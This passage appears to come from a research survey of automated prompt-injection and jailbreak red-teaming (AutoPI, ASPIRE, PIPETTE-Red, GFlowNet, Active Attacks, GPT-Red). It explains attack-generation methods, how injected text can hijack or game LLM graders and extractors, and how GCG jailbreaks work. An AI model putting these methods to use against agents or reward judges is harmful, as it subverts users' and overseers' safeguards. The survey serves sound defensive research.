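| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 4 of 97 | 3 | 5 |
| AutoDojo | 4 of 57 | 1 | 1 |
| PIMiner | 5 of 97 | 2 | 4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 5 of 97 | 4 | 7 |
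| AutoPI, full search | 6 of 97 | 5 | 9 |

Damianakis and Psounis report this as a success rate 20% to 50% higher than the three rivals' and class coverage 25% to 400% higher. These percentages are correct but rest on one or two extra scenarios. The fixed template alone accounts for four broken scenarios and three of the classes. Beyond those four scenarios, AutoPI broke two and no rival broke more than one. The attackers also had unequal numbers of attempts, from 30 per scenario for AutoDojo to 529 for AutoPI. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about which attacker is best against a resistant model. It is better evidence that all four automated attackers struggled, even under a permissive threat model.

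### ASPIRE's two searches

AutoPI takes the attack's location and goal from the benchmark. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) also searches over these choices. Each test combines a *consequence*, such as an unauthorized payment, with an injection method and an *environment*, such as a calendar entry. After every test, ASPIRE updates a map of the routes by which planted text might reach an action.

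Two language-model "experts" use the map to propose tests. The *explore* expert looks for untried combinations, and the *exploit* expert repeats, repairs and extends promising ones. He and colleagues ran each expert alone and then both together on AgentDojo, against Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Search | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
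| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit expert had a higher success rate than the explore expert but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities, partly because, when working alone, it could use only the candidates that ASPIRE had listed before the first test. Each distinct combination counts as a vulnerability, so the same method in an email and in a calendar entry counts twice, and the 81 vulnerabilities are not 81 separate techniques.

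ASPIRE also writes the user's request, which an outside attacker can't do. The request is harmless but designed to lead the agent to the injected text. Two published attackers that only rewrote injections for fixed requests succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests. Comparing them with ASPIRE doesn't separate the benefit of a better search from the benefit of choosing what the user asks.

The best defence by success rate can differ from the best by coverage. In He and colleagues' tests, a detector called PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed 18.8% of the unique vulnerabilities and PI-Guard only 12.5%. Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked at least once.

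### Can a fixed list reveal an unlisted technique?

Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed in advance. AutoPI has the same limitation, because both its sweep and its labelling are restricted to listed sub-techniques. An attacker could reach 100% coverage against a target that is still vulnerable to an attack nobody has catalogued.

Damianakis and Psounis's best reply is that the six classes come from an account of how a model handles an instruction, so they may also cover attacks nobody has seen yet. To test this, they collected 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. About half described how an attack is constructed, and the rest described something else, such as its goal. None required a seventh class, which they call evidence but not proof.

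PIAtlas provides fairly weak evidence about unknown attacks. The earlier schemes describe attacks that people already knew about. Because every injection gives an instruction, PIAtlas also uses instruction manipulation as the default class for any text that meets no other class's test. Annotators could therefore file a new kind of attack as a plain command without noticing anything unusual.

A sweep could also miss an attack that fits one of its classes. For example, GPT-Red learned to forge the target's private reasoning, which PIAtlas puts under structural spoofing as a kind of fabricated conversation turn. But a model asked to fabricate a turn might write a hundred fake user messages and never forge the target's reasoning.

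Damianakis and Psounis expect the list to grow, and AutoPI can sweep a new entry without code changes. A new class must meet four conditions, one of which is that it appears in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents. This keeps the taxonomy tidy, but a new class joins the list only after the attack has become public, and a red team wants to find it before then.

AutoPI requests one sub-technique at a time, so it leaves many combinations untested, even among the listed techniques. There are 8,646 possible pairs and 374,660 possible triples, far too many to try in every scenario.

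ASPIRE is less tied to a list because it adds methods invented for the agent under test. In one case it put its instructions in the title of an empty chat channel, and the agent invited outsiders to the workspace. PIAtlas would classify that attack by its wording, not its unusual location. But if every target has its own list of methods, as Damianakis and Psounis note, nobody can compare coverage between attackers.

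Researchers could test the objection directly by deleting one technique from AutoPI's list, running the search, and having annotators with the complete list check whether any successful injection used the deleted technique. The sweep might find it by accident, since its output sometimes differs from what was requested. Damianakis and Psounis have run AutoPI only with PIAtlas and leave other taxonomies to future work. Until someone runs such a test, high coverage is good evidence that an attacker has tried the known techniques, but very little evidence about unknown ones.

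## Can the reward recognise a new technique?

AutoPI can count techniques because Damianakis and Psounis gave it a list. To reward an attacker for a technique that isn't on any list, trainers need a way to tell whether two attacks work the same way. Comparing the texts won't show this, because two attacks can share a technique even if their wording differs as much as the sentences about Grandma's biscuits and the head gardener's tulips.

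One attack can use several techniques at once. For example, "Grandma already said yes, and the biscuits will be stale by dinner" adds urgency to a claim of authority. If an attacker has used each technique before, it isn't obvious whether the combination should count as new. This question comes up often, because the median template in the collection behind PIAtlas combines three techniques from two classes.

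Language models can sort attacks fairly consistently when they have a list to sort by. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label each attack three times, then compared pairs of runs by dividing the number of labels both gave by the number either gave. The average was 0.96 for the six classes, 0.90 for techniques and 0.84 for sub-techniques. Even very simple attacks caused some disagreement. AutoDojo's four successes against Claude Haiku 5.5 all used the same text, which just stated the attacker's goal. All three runs called it a plain command, but they put it under two different sub-techniques. An attacker rewarded for new sub-techniques would sometimes be rewarded for this kind of disagreement.

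### How PIPETTE-Red describes an attack

PIPETTE-Red starts with no list and builds one from its own successes. *PIPETTE* (He et al.) adapts the method from research on jailbreaks.

A small language model, the *extractor*, reads each successful injection and writes a separate record for each trick it finds. The record contains a short name, the exact passage that contains the trick, and an explanation of how it works. The explanation leaves out the particular task, so that a different email address or account number doesn't make an old trick look new. For both the biscuits and the tulips, the explanation should be that the text claims prior approval from someone in authority.

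Thousands of these explanations will describe the same few tricks in different words, and some will blend two tricks together. He and colleagues turn each explanation into an embedding and apply *sparse dictionary learning*, which looks for a small set of components that can be mixed to rebuild all the embeddings:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|X - D\Gamma\|_F^2 + \alpha\,\|\Gamma\|_{1,1}$$

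Each column of $X$ is one explanation, each column of $D$ is one component, and $\Gamma$ holds the amount of each component in each explanation. The first term measures how badly the mixtures match the originals. The second term adds up the amounts, which pushes each explanation to use only a few components.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, with claims of authority at (1, 0) and appeals to urgency at (0, 1). An explanation that blends the two might sit at (0.6, 0.8). A program that sorts explanations into groups might well put the blend in a third group. A dictionary can represent the blend as 0.6 of the authority component plus 0.8 of the urgency component, so it doesn't count as a new technique.

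PIPETTE-Red's dictionary has 32 components. Each starts as a list of numbers, so the program finds the explanations that best reconstruct it, and a language model uses them to write a name, a definition and an example. One covers injections where the attacker pretends the agent has finished its task and is ready for new instructions. Another covers injections where the attacker presents a request as an item in the agent's own workflow.

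When another attack succeeds, the program rebuilds the attack's explanation from the existing components and picks the five that contribute most. This step alone can't detect a new trick, because the trick's embedding will still partly match loosely related components. A second language model, the *grader*, reads the five definitions together with the attack and rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain it. The *explainability score* is this rating rescaled to 0–1 and averaged over the attack's records.

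### What a new technique earns

If $s$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, and $E$ is the explainability score, the coverage reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = s\,(1 - E)$$

| Attack | $s$ | $E$ | Coverage reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with a familiar technique | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Succeeds with a new technique | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fails, however new it is | 0 | any | 0 |

Multiplying by success stops the attacker from earning the reward with strange text that doesn't work.

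The attacker also earns an ordinary reward for success and a smaller one for using the right format. He and colleagues calculate an advantage for each reward separately and then add the advantages, with weights of 1 for success, 0.5 for coverage and 0.25 for format. Adding the three rewards together before applying GRPO could let the pass-or-fail rewards outweigh the coverage reward.

PIPETTE-Red writes six attacks for each scenario. The next table shows one such group, in which one attack succeeds with a new technique, three succeed with a familiar one and two fail. The scores come from the first table, and all six attacks have the right format.

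| Attack | Success advantage | Coverage advantage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technique | +0.71 | +2.21 | +1.81 |
| Familiar technique (three attacks) | +0.71 | −0.32 | +0.55 |
| Failure (two attacks) | −1.41 | −0.63 | −1.73 |

With the success reward alone, all four successful attacks would have had an advantage of +0.71. With the full reward, the update still reinforces the familiar technique, but it reinforces the new one more than three times as strongly.

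With separate advantages, however, one stray rating can influence an update as much as a real discovery. Suppose all six attacks succeed with the same old technique, and the grader gives five of them a 5 and the sixth a 4 over some small detail. The success advantages are all zero, but the coverage rewards are 0 for the first five and 0.25 for the sixth, which gives the sixth a coverage advantage of +2.24. Because GRPO divides by the spread within the group, the sixth would have had the same advantage if it had used a completely new technique and earned the full reward of 1.

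### Why the dictionary has to keep its old entries

If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one working technique missing from it and repeat that technique until training ended. The fixed reference attacks that Padmakumar and colleagues used had the same weakness. A dictionary that covered only recent attacks would let the attacker stop using a technique for a while and later earn the reward for it again.

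He and colleagues therefore rebuild the dictionary every 25 training steps. They keep the old records and add records of new successes only if their explainability is below 0.5. Without this cutoff, thousands of copies of a popular technique would dominate the reconstruction error, and the dictionary's components would represent small differences between those copies.

The collection of records grows, but the dictionary stays at 32 components. AutoPI's version of PIAtlas has 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. If an attacker discovered most of those, the dictionary would have to be larger or describe many of them as mixtures of components.

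The schedule also leaves gaps. There is no dictionary for the first 25 steps, so the attacker gets no coverage reward while it may be settling on its first working technique. After that, a new technique keeps its high reward until the next rebuild, so at 72 attacks per step the attacker could use it up to 1,800 times. Some delay is probably useful, since an attacker that lost the reward after one success would have little chance to learn the technique.

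The cutoff can keep a new trick out of the dictionary, because it applies to the attack's average score. For example, an injection might use three tricks, two that the dictionary explains completely and one that it doesn't explain at all. The average is 0.67, so the injection earns a coverage reward of 0.33. But 0.67 is above the cutoff, so none of its records enter the dictionary. Unless the attacker also uses the new trick in a simpler injection, the trick will still count as new after every rebuild, and the same mixture can keep earning the reward.

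### The test on unseen attacks

To test whether PIPETTE-Red finds techniques that other attackers use, He and colleagues used ChatInject, a published family of attacks that forge chat formatting. None of the attackers they compared had trained on it. At nine points in training, they built a dictionary from each attacker's successful attacks so far and had the grader rate how well that dictionary explained the ChatInject attacks. If an attacker keeps discovering techniques that ChatInject also uses, its score should rise.

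| Attacker | Scenarios broken, Qwen3-4B | ChatInject score, Qwen3-4B | Scenarios broken, Llama-3.1-8B | ChatInject score, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | about 0.20 | 25.2% | about 0.35 |
| PISmith | 68.8% | flat or falling after the second point | 27.3% | flat or falling after the second point |
| PIPETTE-Red | 70.5% | about 0.60 | 41.1% | about 0.77 |

There were 560 scenarios, and a scenario counts as broken if the attacker succeeded in it at least once during training. PIPETTE-Red broke the most scenarios on both targets, so the coverage reward evidently didn't reduce its success much. PISmith broke twice as many scenarios as RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, but its dictionary got no better at explaining ChatInject as its successes increased.

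These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the coverage reward, because He and colleagues didn't train a version of PIPETTE-Red without it. Their only ablation removed parts of the defender's training. PIPETTE-Red also differed from the other attackers in ways unrelated to the reward. It attacked 12 scenarios at each step, while RL-Hammer and PISmith attacked four, with many more attempts at each. A wider mix of scenarios may itself encourage a wider mix of attacks. Before reinforcement learning, PIPETTE-Red was also trained on some of AgentDojo's simpler injections, including one that imitates a system message, which is somewhat similar to forging a chat turn. This earlier training probably doesn't explain why the score kept rising late in reinforcement learning, but it could have helped.

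Using the same grader for the reward and the test is also somewhat circular. A dictionary of vague components would score well on any attack, since a definition like "gives the agent a reason to comply" explains nearly all of them. The prompt for naming components warns against overly broad names, but the test has no control, such as a set of attacks the dictionary shouldn't explain, to show that the warning worked. ChatInject is also a single attack family, and its forged chat formatting falls under just one of PIAtlas's six classes.

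Defenders trained against PIPETTE-Red resisted unseen attacks better than those trained against its rivals, so the grader's quirks probably don't explain all of the difference between the attackers.

### The Gemini 4 red-teaming system

Google DeepMind has also moved towards rewarding techniques. Google describes older automated attacks that looked for anything that worked. One added random tokens to an injection, kept those that made success more likely, and repeated this until the attack succeeded. This kind of search cannot favour a new technique over a new string of tokens.

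Damianakis and Psounis, citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), say that the red-teaming system for Gemini 4 is rewarded for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate a model, not for new wordings. One reason is that a defender trained on repetitive attacks learns to recognise only one pattern.

Damianakis and Psounis group this system with ASPIRE because both attackers draw their strategies from sets that are unpublished or partly specific to one target. Outsiders therefore can't compare its coverage with AutoPI's, and the design is better evidence of what Google thinks is worth rewarding than of how well the reward works.

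The figures taken from the report measure how well a model resists attack. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out less often against an attacker restricted to forged conversation turns than against one free to try anything, which suggests a problem for any reward based on novelty. Once an attacker has earned credit for a few successes with forged turns, the novelty reward pushes it towards other techniques, even if it has barely begun to exploit the weakness. PIPETTE-Red's separate reward for success offsets this, since the attacker still gains by getting better at a technique it has already used. A developer who wants to know how bad each weakness is would do well to follow the broad search with a narrow one for each technique found.

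### Fooling the extractor and the grader

PIPETTE-Red learns to write text that makes language models abandon their instructions, and the extractor and the grader are both language models that read this text. The extractor has only 1.7 billion parameters and the grader 14 billion. The extractor is prompted to treat the injection as untrusted data and never follow instructions inside it, but a successful injection is one that gets past this kind of separation between data and instructions in another model. If some phrase made the grader return a 1, the attack would earn the full coverage reward, and training would make the phrase more common. He and colleagues don't report that this happened, but they acknowledge that they haven't checked the grader's ratings against human labels.

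The attacker might not even need to hijack the grader, because the scoring rules are generous to small additions. The grader lists the parts of a trick, marks each as critical or not, and checks which parts the known components cover. Critical parts count double. Consider a trick with two critical parts and one minor part:

| What the known components miss | Share covered | Rating | Coverage reward if the attack succeeds |
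|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/5 | 5 | 0 |
| The minor part | 4/5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| One critical part | 3/5 | 1 | 1 |

The last rating would be 2, but under the rules it drops by a point when a critical part is missing. An attacker can so get half the maximum by adding one minor detail to an old trick, if the grader counts that detail as part of how the trick works. RL-Hammer's unrelated opening questions were such a detail, and they completely misled the model that Wen and colleagues used to rate similarity. The extractor may do better, because it is prompted to list only mechanisms and ignore surface wording.

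Researchers could check this fairly easily by changing the letter case of attacks that PIPETTE-Red's dictionary already explains, or adding irrelevant openings to them, and seeing whether the explainability score stays near 1. They could then score attacks that people agree use some other technique and see whether the score falls. Testing on ordinary attacks would not be enough, because PIPETTE-Red's grader has to stay accurate against an attacker that earns reward from the grader's mistakes. Claude's labels for AutoPI were fairly reliable, but no attacker had trained against them.

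Refusals are another difficulty. When Damianakis and Psounis had Claude label attacks, the provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the calls, and they excluded 119 texts with fewer than two labels. Their one-off analysis could proceed with some data missing, mostly from two of the rival attackers, but in a training loop the program needs a score for every attack. If it treated a blocked attack as unexplained, the attacker would learn to write text that triggers the filter.

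### New to the attacker

Even a reliable grader would measure novelty only against the attacker's own successes. Pretending to be a system administrator is an old trick, but it counts as new the first time PIPETTE-Red succeeds with it after the first dictionary is in place. Trainers could fill the dictionary with published attacks before training starts, which would reserve the coverage reward for techniques that are also new to defenders. He et al. didn't try this, and it would make early training harder because the easiest successes would earn little coverage reward.

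What counts as new also depends on the target. PIPETTE-Red adds a technique to its dictionary only if the technique works on the model it trains against. He and colleagues used four open models as targets, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Against a target as resistant as Claude Haiku 5.5, which AutoPI and its rivals rarely broke, the dictionary may stay almost empty. The coverage reward would then almost always be zero, however original the failed attempts were.

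The reward does not depend on whether anyone would use the technique, and a longer history or a harder target would not change that. A technique that criminals already rely on earns the same reward as one that would never occur to them, as long as both work and the dictionary explains neither. This is reasonable for a developer looking for unknown weaknesses, since adversaries may pick up the second technique later. But a developer who wants to know which weaknesses people are exploiting now needs a source other than the attacker's history.

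## Can training aim for a spread of attacks instead of the best one?

PIPETTE-Red gives its attacker extra reward for using a new technique. Researchers have also tried to get varied attacks without rewarding variety directly. Some train the attacker to sample attacks in proportion to their reward, so that the second-best attack appears almost as often as the best. Others keep changing the target, so that old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones.

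### Sampling in proportion to reward

Suppose there are two equally large groups of attacks, and each attack earns a reward of 0.9 in the first group and 0.8 in the second. An attacker that maximizes reward should write only attacks from the first group. An attacker that samples in proportion to reward draws about 53% of its attacks (0.9/1.7) from the first group and about 47% from the second.

*Generative flow networks* (GFlowNets) learn to sample this way. Researchers have used them to propose molecules and biological sequences, where a varied list of good candidates is more useful than a single winner. If an attacker writes text $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, and the text earns reward $R(y)$, the goal is

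$$\pi(y) = \frac{R(y)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the total reward of all possible texts. Nobody can add up this total, so *Trajectory balance* (2022) treats $Z$ as an unknown that the model estimates during training. The loss for each text is

$$\big(\log Z + \log \pi(y) - \log R(y)\big)^2$$

which is zero when $Z\,\pi(y) = R(y)$. The "trajectory" is the series of choices that produces the text, one token after another. Older losses compared neighbouring steps, so a reward at the end of a text could take many updates to affect the choice of its first words. Trajectory balance scores the whole series at once, which speeds up learning but can make the updates noisier.

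For example, suppose only two attacks exist, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, so that $Z$ is 1.7. If the attacker writes the better one 90% of the time, $Z\,\pi(y)$ is 1.53 for that attack and 0.17 for the other. Because 1.53 is above the better attack's reward of 0.9 and 0.17 is below the other's reward of 0.8, training makes the better attack less common, whereas a reward for success alone would not correct this overuse.

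The formula applies to individual texts, not techniques. If one technique has a million working wordings and another has a thousand, and all of them earn the same reward, a perfectly trained GFlowNet will use the first technique a thousand times as often.

### The first GFlowNet attacker

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, were the first to train an attacker this way. Their reward was roughly

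$$R(y) = s(y)^{1/\beta}\;\pi_0(y)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $s(y)$ is the probability that a classifier gives to the target's reply being toxic, and $\pi_0$ is again the starting model, which favours ordinary prose. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ matter a great deal. With $\beta = 1$, groups that score 0.9 and 0.8 for toxicity get 53% and 47% of the attacks, if their texts are equally fluent. With $\beta = 0.1$ they get 76% and 24%, and with $\beta = 0.01$ the ratio is about 130,000 to 1. A GFlowNet can therefore narrow almost as much as an attacker that maximizes reward.

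The version of this reward in *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) has the same ideal solution as ordinary training with a KL penalty, so any advantage must come from how the attacker learns. Most reinforcement learning methods learn only from attacks the attacker has just written, so an attacker that stops using a technique gets no more evidence about it. A GFlowNet can also learn from a store of earlier attacks, including kinds it now rarely writes.

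Lee and colleagues still found the two weights hard to balance, especially against targets with safety training. They added a second stage that collects every prompt that passed thresholds for both success and fluency, then trains a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them all equally. This stage took less than 5% of the total training time. The next table shows how often attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, drew toxic replies from that model and from two others.

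| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Hong's curiosity bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet alone | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% |

The plain attacker wrote nearly the same prompt every time, and that prompt worked on only one of the ten other models in the full test. The curiosity bonus probably did so badly because its weights didn't suit these targets. Zhao and colleagues also saw its success drop sharply against Llama chat models at the standard settings.

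The imitation stage gives equal weight to every prompt above the thresholds, so the finished attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward. Like DiveR-CT, this stage requires attacks to reach a set level of success rather than maximize it. The GFlowNet found the varied set of prompts to imitate. It collected 9,021 such prompts against Llama-2-7b-chat, while the curiosity-driven attacker collected none.

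### Stable-GFlowNet

A bad estimate of $Z$ can disrupt training even when the attacker's proportions are right. If the estimate is half the true value, $Z\,\pi(y)$ is too low for every text, and each update raises the probability of whichever texts the attacker happened to write, so chance starts to influence which attacks become common. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) say in *Stable-GFlowNet* that this can make training unstable and cause mode collapse.

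Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, removes $Z$ by comparing two attacks at a time:

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}$$

In the two-attack example, the attacker should write the better attack 1.125 times as often as the other, whatever $Z$ is. Kwon and colleagues prove that this condition has the same ideal solution as trajectory balance. They also skip pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because the difference may come only from random variation in the target's replies.

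Kwon and colleagues' remaining change deals with errors by the toxicity classifier, which often gives gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3. An attacker that maximizes reward can ignore gibberish once it finds something that scores 0.9. A GFlowNet is meant to sample texts in proportion to their scores, so it should keep writing gibberish, and there are far more gibberish texts than real attacks. If a thousand real attacks score 0.9 and a million gibberish texts score 0.2, proportional sampling produces gibberish 99.6% of the time. When Kwon and colleagues trained with the classifier's score alone, they found no successful attacks with either the old loss or the new one.

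Multiplying the reward by the starting model's probability for the text removes most gibberish, but it also makes unusual attacks rare. Stable-GFlowNet instead sets a prompt's reward to zero if its least likely tokens are too improbable. All other prompts keep their full reward.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method with an attacker and a target that each had 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled 1,024 prompts from each attacker, grouped the successful ones by embedding, and counted the groups as unique attacks.

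| Attacker | Attack success rate | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
| Curiosity bonus | 36.8% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The fluency cutoff accounts for much of the gain. With the old loss, replacing the starting model's probability with the cutoff raised the count from 14 to 67. Comparing attacks in pairs then raised it to 108, and skipping near-equal pairs raised it to 121.

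The count depends on how the embeddings group the prompts, so Kwon and colleagues' other test, which doesn't use this grouping, is a useful check. They trained the target to refuse the earlier GFlowNet's attacks, and 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still worked. When they trained it to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's attacks instead, only 0.03% of the earlier GFlowNet's attacks worked. Results on other models were less one-sided. Against Llama-3.2-3B, the earlier GFlowNet succeeded more often (32% compared with 15% for Stable-GFlowNet), though both rates varied widely between runs. The earlier GFlowNet's successes also formed only 6 groups, while Stable-GFlowNet's formed 52.

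These experiments mostly measure how much the attacks vary in subject. A request for help with fraud and a request for help with stalking would probably count as two different attacks even if both were plain questions. This measurement helps a developer find which forbidden subjects a weak model will discuss, but it is little help in finding how many techniques could break a stronger one.

Proportional sampling reproduces the judge's biases and mistakes, so the choice of judge also affects what a GFlowNet learns. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) trained attackers in English and Turkish and switched the safety classifier used as the judge from Qwen3Guard to Llama Guard 3. The English attacks became less successful but more varied, while the Turkish attacks changed in the opposite way. If the new classifier also scored the finished attacks,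 part of the change may come from the scoring rather than the attacks themselves.

### Making old attacks stop working

Yun and colleagues found that a GFlowNet could still settle on one subject. All three of the examples they print from the older method ask how to find out where somebody lives. Their own method, Active Attacks, repeats three steps:

1. The attacker trains against the current target, and the program saves the prompts that work.
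2. The target trains to refuse the saved prompts.
3. The trainers reset the attacker to its starting model and empty its store of past attacks.

After five rounds, a new attacker learns to imitate the prompts from all of them. Starting with a new attacker matters because one that has already settled on a narrow range of attacks seldom tries others, so it may learn little when the target changes.

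Yun and colleagues compared the two methods by training a separate copy of the target to refuse each attacker's prompts, then testing each copy with the other attacker's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on GFlowNet prompts, while the GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts. The relative gain of more than 400 times that Yun and colleagues report is so large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero. The 31.28% rate is more informative because it shows that the GFlowNet missed many attacks that Active Attacks found.

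Retraining the target added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours, or roughly 6%. Variety rose over the first five rounds, then levelled off. Here too, variety was measured mainly by subject, using a safety classifier's categories of harm.

### When the defender changes too little

The range of attacks from Tava's attacker narrowed even though its defender was also training, which seems to contradict Active Attacks. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) added the missing comparison with a fixed defender, using the same models and reward.

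| | Defender keeps training | Defender stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Diversity retention after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Attacks that beat the original defender after 24 updates | 84% | 67% |
| Attacks with the most common opening, updates 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% |

Training the defender seems to have delayed the narrowing but not prevented it. Even the delay is uncertain, because Tava ran each version only once. The two runs had already diverged before the first defender update, when their settings were still identical. Unusually large early updates may have pushed the fixed-defender run towards narrowing sooner.

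The defender probably changed too little for old attacks to stop working. Each of its updates took only about 12 optimization steps, and over the last four attacker updates 57% to 65% of attacks still worked against it. An attack was about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack in the previous batch had succeeded. Tava found nearly the same advantage whether or not the defender had just been updated, so the attacker could still gain by repeating itself. Unlike Yun and colleagues, Tava never reset the attacker.

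Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their attacker stuck to its fictional framings while the defender trained alongside it. They suggest training against a varied pool of defenders instead, or giving the attacker several system messages, but they tested neither.

### One model on both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, which uses a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request from a dataset, and the defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. The attacker can also win by disguising a harmless request so that the defender refuses it, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

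Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied, measured by embedding distance, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The difference was larger when GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3% of the fixed-defender attacker's output, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. But self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all, so a changing opponent was not enough by itself to produce variety.

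Liu and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee for a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero. If an attack could push the defender's score below zero at equilibrium, the attacker would use it and the defender would do better by refusing, so no such attack can exist. The guarantee holds only at equilibrium, which real training may never reach, and "safe" means only that the judge gives the answer a score of at least zero.

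### GPT-Red's many defenders

GPT-Red trains against several defenders at once. In each round, it faces one defender and can practise on it before submitting an attack. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns reward if a valid attack succeeds, and the defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Both models learn from the result.

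Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks in early experiments with only one defender. Adding defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each defender's particular weakness.

Training against a pool of defenders encourages variety only if no single attack works best on all of them. Suppose one technique works 90% of the time on defender A and 10% on defender B, while another works 10% of the time on A and 80% on B. If the attacker meets each defender equally often, using only one technique gives it a success rate of 50% or 45%. Matching the technique to the defender raises that to 85%, so an attacker rewarded only for success has a reason to keep both. It also needs a way to tell the defenders apart, which GPT-Red gets from its practice attempts. But if a third technique worked 90% of the time on both defenders, the attacker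 could use it everywhere and would have no reason to keep the other two.

Wallace and colleagues tested this with an early version of GPT-Red, trained against nine fixed defenders. They took the attacks it had found against each defender and tried them on the other eight. The attacks often failed against those other defenders, which Wallace and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-Red had tailored each attack to its original target.

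GPT-Red found attacks that worked against different defenders and weren't interchangeable, so it must have had more than one attack. Failure to transfer alone wouldn't show variety, since Lee and colleagues' plain attacker wrote almost the same prompt every time and failed against nine of ten other models. The GPT-Red test doesn't show whether its attacks used different techniques or only different wordings that suited particular models, and it doesn't include an attacker trained against a single defender for comparison.

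The other evidence about GPT-Red's variety is qualitative. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for the collapse against a single defender, and they judged the finished attacker's variety by reading its attacks. Reading can reveal repetition that metrics miss, as it did with RL-Hammer, but without a count, nobody can compare GPT-Red's variety with other attackers'.

### Cycles and artificial weaknesses

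When an attacker and a defender train against each other, they can cycle through the same techniques without either improving. The defender may learn to resist one technique and forget how to resist another. The attacker then switches to the second until the defender relearns how to resist it, and then returns to the first.

Wallace and colleagues checked whether their attacker was going in circles by saving versions of the attacker and defender throughout a training run and testing them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every version of the defender, while an attacker going in circles should have become worse against some of them. This is good evidence of real progress, though it comes from one kind of task, in which the attacker tries to make the defender disobey a higher-ranking instruction. Active Attacks takes a simpler precaution by keeping the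 prompts from every round for the final training.

Self-play doesn't remove the judge's errors either, and it can teach them to the defender. In GPT-Red's exercise with the faulty emoji rule, the defender could avoid a penalty only by not answering in Chinese, which would make it less useful without making it safer. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) have the judge compare pairs of outputs instead of scoring each separately. They hope this will leave attackers and defenders fewer errors to exploit, but a judge that consistently prefers the wrong answer would still mislead both.

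Attacks can also depend on weaknesses that exist only in training. By the fifth round of Active Attacks, the target has learned to refuse much more than the developer's original model did, and some new attacks may work only because of that extra training. This risk is lower for GPT-Red because its defenders included OpenAI's earlier production models. In either case, a developer can rerun each attack on the model that people will use and discard those that fail.

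## Does rewarding fluent, likely or stealthy attacks make them realistic?

Attacks that work on the real model can still look unlike anything a person would write, so many trainers reward text that is fluent, likely to occur, or hard to notice. These properties are easier to measure than realism, but rewarding them can steer an attacker away from attacks that real adversaries could use.

### From gibberish to perplexity filters

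The usual measure of fluency is *perplexity*, which shows how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the $i$-th of $n$ words the probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying the inverses gives 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, which is the sentence's perplexity. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the last word had a probability of one in a million instead, the perplexity would be about 89.

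Attackers began to care about perplexity in 2023, when Zou and colleagues published a jailbreak method called GCG. It appends a string of tokens to a forbidden request, uses the target model's gradients to find promising replacements for those tokens, and keeps the ones that work best. The search doesn't favour readable text, so the result is usually gibberish. Two research groups soon proposed filters that reject prompts with high perplexity.

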